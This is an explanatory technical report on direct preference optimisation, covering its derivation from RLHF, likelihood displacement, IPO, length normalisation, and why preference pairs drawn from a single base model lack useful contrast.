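# Direct preference optimisation and the limits of preference data from a single base model

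## What preference pairs are and where they come from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one better than the other, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first ChatGPT. It is usually cheapest to have a single model write both responses, but two responses from one model tend to resemble each other, which limits what the model being trained can learn from comparing them.

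### How a language model produces a response

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows for a prompt x and a response y:

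π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

A model draws each token at random, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The program divides the model's raw score for each possible token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If one token has a probability of 80% and the only alternative has 20% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes those figures to 94% and 6%, while raising it to 1.5 changes them to 72% and 28%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and repeated samples come out the same. Two other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the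 k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token.

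Imitation of this kind gives the model no examples of responses to avoid, and does not show when one acceptable answer is better than another. Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should know of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. In practice, people also often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

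### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The label records only which response was preferred, so both may be good or both may be poor.

To learn from such labels, researchers need an assumption about how they arise, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, a number for its quality, and that the labeller's choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two rewards:

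P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If response A has reward 2 and response B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and labellers should choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises that to 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because only the difference counts. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

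The assumption fits real choices reasonably well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to score responses, then compared the logistic curve with how often crowdworkers had picked the higher-scoring response. The match was very close for a model trained on helpfulness alone. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident.

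Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of individual labels, where chance would give 50%. The Bradley-Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward, although some of it surely arises because people want different things.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model modified to return a single score for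 a response. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to push the preferred response's score above the other's. Finally, the model in training wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more probable.

That last stage maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

average reward of the policy's responses − beta × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

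The reference model is a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and beta sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data. Without the penalty, the policy could find odd responses that score highly but read badly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the policy may also lose variety and collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

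Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons, and also preferred it to the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. But the InstructGPT recipe requires a separate reward model and repeated sampling during training. DPO has the same objective but needs neither, because it computes its loss directly from the preference pairs.

### Making a preference dataset

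Building a preference dataset involves choosing prompts, sampling responses to them and labelling the responses. Describing the dataset's size takes at least three numbers, which are easy to confuse: prompts, responses sampled per prompt, and pairs formed per prompt. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so InstructGPT's labellers, who ranked four to nine responses at a time, produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs overlap heavily because each response appears in several of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together as if they were independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They got much better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

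Labels can come from people, from a judge (a language model asked to rate or compare responses) or from a reward model that scores several samples, with the highest labelled as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Some datasets are built without comparing responses. In Intel's orca\_dpo\_pairs, mentioned in *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the chosen response always comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from a much weaker 13-billion-parameter model.

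A generator is a model that writes responses for a dataset. The data are on-policy if the generator is the model being trained, and off-policy if the responses come from any other source. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference model writes both responses. Training starts from that same model, so the data are on-policy at first and become less so as the policy changes. People who download a public dataset often lack the model that generated its responses. For them, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses, which brings the reference model closer to the data.

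Most writers, including Lambert, use "base model" to mean a pretrained model before any instruction training. In this report, it means the single model that generated all the responses in a preference dataset. That model has usually had some instruction training already.

Two well-known safety datasets have a base model in this second sense. One is the first tranche of HH-RLHF, the collection that Bai and colleagues built. All its responses come from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if every conversation began with a prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more harmful one, which became the rejected response. The conversation continued from that response and so tended to get worse, and Bai and colleagues advise others against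 this design. Later tranches used other models, including a series trained with RLHF, so HH-RLHF as a whole is not single-model data.

The other dataset is BeaverTails, from Peking University. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled several responses per prompt from Alpaca-7B. They raised the temperature to 1.5 to get more varied responses, with top-k at 30 and top-p at 0.95. Crowdworkers ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict, because clear instructions for making an illegal drug count as both helpful and very harmful. Agreement between crowdworkers was about 62% on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness.

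*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) instead used a pool of 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open ones, and drew four at random to answer each prompt. The researchers wanted varied responses, and they wanted to avoid spurious features, which are properties such as style or length that predict the label without being a reason for it. If one family of models always wrote the best answers, a model trained on the data could learn to favour that family's style. The pool therefore included weak and strong members of the same family, so that the same style appeared at several levels of quality. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

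| Dataset | Generators | Prompts | Responses | Comparisons | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness data, first tranche | one 52B model | roughly 10,000 conversations | two per comparison | 42,000 | crowdworkers |
| BeaverTails, larger version | Alpaca-7B | 16,851 | 99,734 | 361,903 for each ranking | crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models, four per prompt | 63,967 | 255,864 | 340,025 | GPT-4 |

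BeaverTails has slightly more comparisons than UltraFeedback from about a quarter as many prompts, partly because several crowdworkers judged the same responses. The datasets also differ in subject and labeller. A model trained on UltraFeedback may therefore outperform one trained on BeaverTails for reasons unrelated to how many models generated the responses. Only experiments that keep the prompts and labelling fixed can isolate the effect of the number of models.

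### DPO in current training

According to Lambert, DPO produced no clearly influential model until late 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training). Many variants followed through 2024. DPO is now usually one of several training stages. A well-documented example is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, a family of models released with all their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) trained the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks including some that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. They report gains at each stage, and credit DPO with improving the model beyond what SFT alone achieved and preparing it for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a long written chain of reasoning, went through the same stages in the same order.

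Other developers no longer use a separate DPO stage. In a newer recipe that Lambert describes, used for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among others, developers follow SFT with extensive reinforcement learning on a set of specialist models, then merge the specialists' skills into one final model.

### AlpacaEval 2 and length-controlled win rate

Many experiments on preference data report results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline would score 50% against itself.

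The judge strongly favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model itself scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. They correct for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how difficult the instruction is. The effect of length levels off as the difference in length grows. After fitting the regression, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's.

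With the correction, the same two instructions moved the baseline's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2%, so raw and corrected figures are not interchangeable. The correction covers only length, so a model can still gain from lists or other formatting that the judge favours.

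## How DPO turns pairs into a training signal

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the RLHF objective. The derivation helps explain how DPO can go wrong, because the loss controls less than the objective does.

### Deriving the loss

Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a known reward r(x, y). For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is to maximise

average over the policy's responses of [ r(x, y) − beta × log( π(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) ]

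Here ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the response, and log is the natural logarithm. The average of the log term over the policy's responses is the KL divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π\*, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r / beta), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by beta and substituting the formula for π\* gives log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π\*). The policy cannot affect log Z(x), and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so no other policy does better.

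For example, suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives answer A a probability of 90% and answer B 10%, but B's reward is higher by 1. With beta at 1, the best policy gives B 23%. With beta at 0.5, B gets 45%, and at 0.1 it gets 99.96%. A small beta lets a modest difference in reward override the reference model almost completely.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because there are far too many possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

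r(x, y) = beta × log( π\*(y | x) / ref(y | x) ) + beta × log Z(x)

The second term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( beta × log( π\*(A | x) / ref(A | x) ) − beta × log( π\*(B | x) / ref(B | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function. The last step replaces π\* with the policy in training and looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. For one pair, this means minimising

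loss = −log σ( beta × log( π(chosen | x) / ref(chosen | x) ) − beta × log( π(rejected | x) / ref(rejected | x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is a response's implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model. The calculation is the same whichever model wrote the responses, so people can run DPO on any preference dataset they download.

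Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality. Every reward function equals some policy's implicit reward, up to an amount that is the same for every response to a given prompt. But a single score per response cannot express every pattern of preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that for any three responses A, B and C, the score differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce their choices, however large the model or the dataset.

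### What a training step does

For each pair, a training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

beta × σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen ) × [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, rises towards 1 if the policy orders the pair wrongly, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows in the right direction. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly or separates only slightly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

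Suppose beta is 0.1 and, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 while that of the rejected response has fallen by 1. The chosen response is now 7.4 times as probable as before. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The loss has fallen from 0.693 at the start to 0.554, and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43.

The loss contains no separate KL penalty. The policy stays near the reference model mainly because the weight shrinks as the margin grows, and beta sets how soon this happens. The weight drops to 5% once the margin reaches about 2.9. To reach that margin, the chosen response must gain about 29 in log-probability relative to the rejected one when beta is 0.1, but only about 6 when beta is 0.5.

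The implicit reward measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the start of training, so a positive margin does not mean the policy is more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. If the reference model's log-probabilities were −120 for the chosen response and −110 for the rejected one, the changes above would bring them to −118 and −111, and the rejected response would still be about 1,100 times as probable as the chosen one.

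In early tests, DPO outperformed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, a GPT-4 judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best temperature. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

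### Likelihood displacement

Now suppose that the chosen response loses 2 in log-probability and the rejected one loses 5. The difference between the changes is still 3, so the loss cannot tell this outcome from the earlier one:

| | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin (beta 0.1) | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
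| Both fall | −2 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the chosen response is about a seventh as probable as at the start. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that in the extreme case where the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the loss reaches its minimum regardless of how probable the chosen response is.

In practice, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses often both fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even as training reduces the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop on held-out test data.

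A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the chosen and rejected responses lose goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they paraphrase it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there.

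Razin and colleagues studied the effect in its simplest form by training models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also fell, from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

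Their explanation starts from how a model picks its next token. The model scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with an internal summary of the text so far. A DPO step shifts that summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards a token with an unrelated or even opposite meaning.

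For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H be the sum of the model's internal vectors across a response. Then

CHES = ⟨H(chosen), H(rejected)⟩ − ‖H(chosen)‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. To test the score, they took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at different levels of similarity and trained a model on each group separately. The higher the CHES score, the more the chosen responses lost probability. With the lowest scores, the chosen responses gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

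These results matter for datasets from a single base model, because its responses tend to be alike. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe prompt twice, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the same model on the resulting pairs. The model already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the researchers used a separate reward model to pick the better one. The training was meant to produce more refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, trained on its own responses in the same way, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

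Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. So did training on human-labelled responses that a varied group of models gave to the same prompts. This changed both the generators and the labelling, so it does not show which mattered. The filtering result is clearer because all the pairs still came from the model being trained. It suggests that sampling from one model is safe here if one response in each pair refuses and the other complies.

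*MaPPO* (2025) summarises another explanation besides similarity, an argument from a later paper by Rafailov that rests on the KL divergence. The average of log(π / ref) over responses sampled from the reference model is −KL(ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so these responses cannot gain log-probability on average. If developers first run SFT on the chosen responses, the reference model learns to produce similar ones, so the average log-probability of the chosen responses should fall. When the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, the rule covers chosen and rejected responses together, so the chosen ones can gain on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. The rule applies to the reference model's whole distribution, so a policy can still break it on particular training examples by memorising them.

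Another explanation is the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Suppose that, partway through a rejected response, the model assigns four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and the response continues with the 1% token. A gradient step against that token lowers its raw score and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The leading token gains about 10 percentage points, mostly from tokens that the step did not target. The push towards the chosen response can cancel this only where the two responses share the preceding text. After they diverge, changes learned on one text affect the other through the model's shared parameters.

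*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing gets stronger as training goes on, because the rejected responses keep becoming less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured the result in a small model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's preference data. The log-likelihood of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. DPO can therefore make a model more likely to write what it already tended to write, even if no labeller preferred it.

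A common remedy is to add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. In *GroupDPO* (2026), which applied a variant of DPO to groups of eight responses, an SFT-trained version of Olmo 3 7B without this term averaged 38.2 on mathematics tests after 200 steps but scored zero on all of them by step 1,139. With the term and the same beta, it finished with an average of 46.5. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which combined an SFT term with a length-normalised form of DPO, the implicit reward of chosen responses stayed within 0.1 of zero while that of rejected responses fell to −14.2. The term kept the chosen responses from losing probability, but nearly all the margin still came from making the rejected ones less likely.

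Adding an SFT term does not always help. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO lowered an older Olmo model's average score on seven general tests by 1.6 points, while DPO with an SFT term lowered it by 4.9. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering out similar pairs raised the refusal rate further.

### Responses that appear in no pair

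The DPO loss refers only to responses in the dataset. It affects all others indirectly, through the model's shared parameters and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that very different probabilities can therefore fit the same data equally well. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and that the dataset compares only the first two. The comparisons can fix only the ratio between those two probabilities. If the ratio should be 2 to 1, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% fit the data perfectly, and so do 2%, 1% and 97%.

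The original objective would rule out the second solution, because its KL penalty covers every response. In DPO, the outcome depends on where training starts, how long it runs and how the network generalises from the pairs it has seen. DPO matches the original objective only if the data include enough of the responses the policy might give, a requirement known as coverage.

The reference model also limits the ideal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a positive number, so a response with a probability of zero stays at zero however high its reward. A real language model gives every token some probability, so no response is ruled out entirely, but a less likely one needs a higher reward to catch up. If response A is 10³⁰ times less likely than response B under the reference model and beta is 0.1, A needs a reward about 6.9 higher than B's to become equally likely.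 Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers would then have to prefer A about 99.9% of the time.

When the reference model also generates the dataset, a response that is very unlikely under that model will almost certainly never be sampled, so its reward can't be learned from a label. Top-k and top-p sampling narrow the data further. A different generator can add such responses to the dataset, and training can then raise their probability, though from a very low starting point.

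*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) works out what DPO would ideally learn from given sources of data. If the reference model writes the rejected responses and beta is 1, the best policy is exactly the distribution that produced the chosen responses. Perfect imitation of the chosen responses would give the same result. More generally, if chosen and rejected responses come from two separate distributions, the best policy is proportional to

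ref(y | x) × ( probability of y among chosen responses / probability of y among rejected responses )^(1/beta)

The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO. This is clearest when beta is 1. When beta is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the ideal policy strongly favours responses that are much more common among the chosen than the rejected, and it may do better than the average chosen response. It still assigns zero probability to any response that could never appear among the chosen ones.

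### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Azar and colleagues also argue that beta can fail to constrain the policy even for responses that appear in the data. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. The Bradley-Terry model can express a preference of 100% only through an infinite difference in reward, so the ideal policy gives B a probability of zero whatever the value of beta.

People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of labellers can agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. Many preference datasets record only one label per pair, which makes every preference look certain. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, and reaches zero only at an infinite margin.

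In theory, RLHF has the same problem, because it has the same ideal policy as DPO. Azar and colleagues think the problem is less severe for RLHF in practice because its reward model underfits. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise those scores minus an explicit KL penalty. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

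Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response would beat another drawn at random from the dataset's generator. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, so raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Log-odds have no upper limit, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect under IPO.

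Azar and colleagues turned this objective into a loss on pairs:

IPO loss = ( gap − 1 / (2 × beta) )²

The gap is the chosen response's change in log-probability minus the rejected response's. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target is a gap of 5. If the gap reaches 7, IPO pushes it back towards 5, while DPO still gives the pair a weight of about 0.33 and keeps widening the gap.

If two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the first, DPO eventually gives the first a probability of 100% at any beta. IPO gives it 62% when beta is 1 and 99.3% when beta is 0.1. Azar and colleagues ran simulations with three possible responses. When one response beat all the others in the data, DPO gave it all the probability, and when one never won, DPO reduced its probability to zero. Changing beta did not prevent either outcome, but under IPO a larger beta kept the policy closer to the reference model.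 The simulations trained on a handful of comparisons for 18,000 steps and did not use language models.

Developers usually train language models with DPO for only one or a few passes through the data, so margins stay finite. A language model also cannot fit every pair separately, and conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial defence. The policy can still drift too far in a short run. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews experiments on over-optimisation, in which true quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. In DPO, the decline can begin during the first pass. This fits the argument for IPO but is weak evidence for it, because RLHF follows the same pattern despite its explicit KL penalty.

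IPO shares several of DPO's problems. Its loss also depends only on the gap, so changes of −2 and −5 count the same as changes of +2 and −1. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's, but not the individual probabilities. IPO's solution is also not unique when the data compare too few responses.

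IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, which, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, is too large for two nearly equal responses and too small for two very different ones. The target may also be too small to reverse the reference model's ordering, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. In the earlier example, where the rejected response began 10 ahead in log-probability, IPO with beta at 0.1 would stop with the rejected response still 5 ahead.

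*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study sampling because IPO's solution treats the reference model and the source of the compared responses separately. A response's score is its win rate against responses from that source. If a single base model wrote all the data, a response scores well by beating that model's typical output, which may be easy.

### Length-normalised DPO

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so in plain DPO longer responses can have larger implicit rewards. If training adds 0.02 to the log-probability of every token, a 100-token response gains 2 and a 400-token response gains 8. Human and AI labellers both tend to prefer longer answers. When the chosen responses are mostly the longer ones, the policy can widen the margin by making long responses more likely.

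Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

loss = −log σ( beta × log( π(chosen | x) / ref(chosen | x) ) / length of chosen − beta × log( π(rejected | x) / ref(rejected | x) ) / length of rejected )

Both responses in the example now gain an average of 0.02 per token. These averages are much smaller than the sums, so developers use a much larger beta, often 5 or more. Beta values from the two versions of the loss are not directly comparable, because the conversion depends on response length. A normalised beta of 5 has the same effect as an ordinary beta of 0.1 for a 50-token response, but 0.01 for a 500-token response.

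The Allen Institute for AI adopted this version for Tülu 3, the predecessor of its Olmo 3 post-training recipe. *Tulu 3* (2024) gives the length bias in preference data as the reason and supports the choice with a comparison on UltraFeedback. The comparison included SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses length normalisation and has no reference model:

| Training after SFT | Settings tried | Average score |
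|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |

Length-normalised DPO achieved the best score, but it was also tried the most times and produced the worst score. Its best run used one pass through the data. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, it scored 53.4, below the 55.2 that plain DPO reached in three passes. The table has no one-pass run of plain DPO, so part of the best run's advantage may come from shorter training.

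Ettinger and colleagues reused the loss and the beta of 5 for Olmo 3. Length normalisation probably matters more for Olmo 3 Think, whose responses contain long chains of reasoning. Two such responses can differ by thousands of tokens, and in plain DPO that gap in length could easily outweigh any difference in quality.

Other evidence on length normalisation is mixed. An appendix to *SimPO* (2024) tested it in ordinary DPO and found a significant gain in only one setting, where the preference data had a strong length bias. The appendix suggests that DPO needs normalisation less than SimPO does because its reference model already adjusts the margin for each pair. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO without normalisation, using summed log-probabilities and a beta of 0.5 on responses of up to 64,000 tokens. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which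 none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple comparisons.

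## Why independent samples from one model resemble each other

In DPO, a model learns only from the differences between the two responses in a preference pair, because whatever they share largely cancels in the update. If both responses open with the same 30 tokens, those tokens add the same amount to each log-probability, and in plain DPO they cancel exactly. If the two responses are identical, the update is zero.

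*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their religious faith, while others would want a secular one. If the base model writes only secular replies, labellers can only choose between those. Religious and secular labellers may well pick the same one, in which case their labels don't show that they differ on whether the reply should affirm faith.

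### How often a rare kind of response appears

Suppose the base model writes a religious reply 4% of the time. The chance that four independent samples include at least one is

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

A pair of samples contrasts the two kinds only if one reply is religious and the other is not, which has a probability of

2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 7.7%

In almost all the remaining pairs, both replies are secular. The same formulas give the figures for other rates:

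| How often the model writes this kind of response | Four samples include at least one | A pair contrasts it with another kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 18.0% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| 96% | almost 100% | 7.7% |

Collecting more pairs raises the number of contrasts but not their share. If 4% of the model's replies are religious, 10,000 pairs contain about 770 that contrast a religious reply with a non-religious one, and 100,000 pairs contain about 7,700. The extra contrasts are useful because labels are noisy and the policy needs training on the difference across many prompts. But the number of other pairs grows in the same proportion, and those pairs train the policy on other differences, such as wording or length. If the model never writes a religious reply, collecting more pairs will not produce any of these contrasts.

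The last row of the table shows that a kind of response the model gives almost every time is as hard to learn about as one it rarely gives, because labellers who like the common kind have almost nothing to compare it with.

These figures assume the same rate on every prompt. If the model writes religious replies half the time on 8% of prompts and never on the others, the average is still 4%. But then only 7.5% of sets of four include a religious reply, and 4% of pairs contain one religious and one non-religious reply.

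### The Community Alignment survey

Zhang and colleagues measured how far this problem affects real models. They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compared people's choices with the answers of 21 language models on two dimensions of values, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

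- Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties and deference to authority. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason and individual autonomy.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security. Self-expression values emphasise diversity, equality, environmental protection and a say in public decisions.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. Every prompt came with four short responses, all written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers picked three by hand to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position. The fourth was the model's default answer. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions above. A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced. In all five countries,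 people's average scores centred near "balanced" but spread widely in every direction, and the countries differed little from one another.

The researchers then sampled the 21 models' own answers to the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. The judge's labels matched the researchers' on 80% to 91% of the hand-picked responses, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores align with only 41% of people's scores. They counted the people whose score on each dimension was at or above the lowest model score for that dimension, so the figure does not mean that any single model suits 41% of people.

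The 41% figure also excludes every case where people chose the default answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Including those choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, but the scores still range widely from traditional to secular-rational. The figure therefore probably understates how often ordinary model answers satisfy people.

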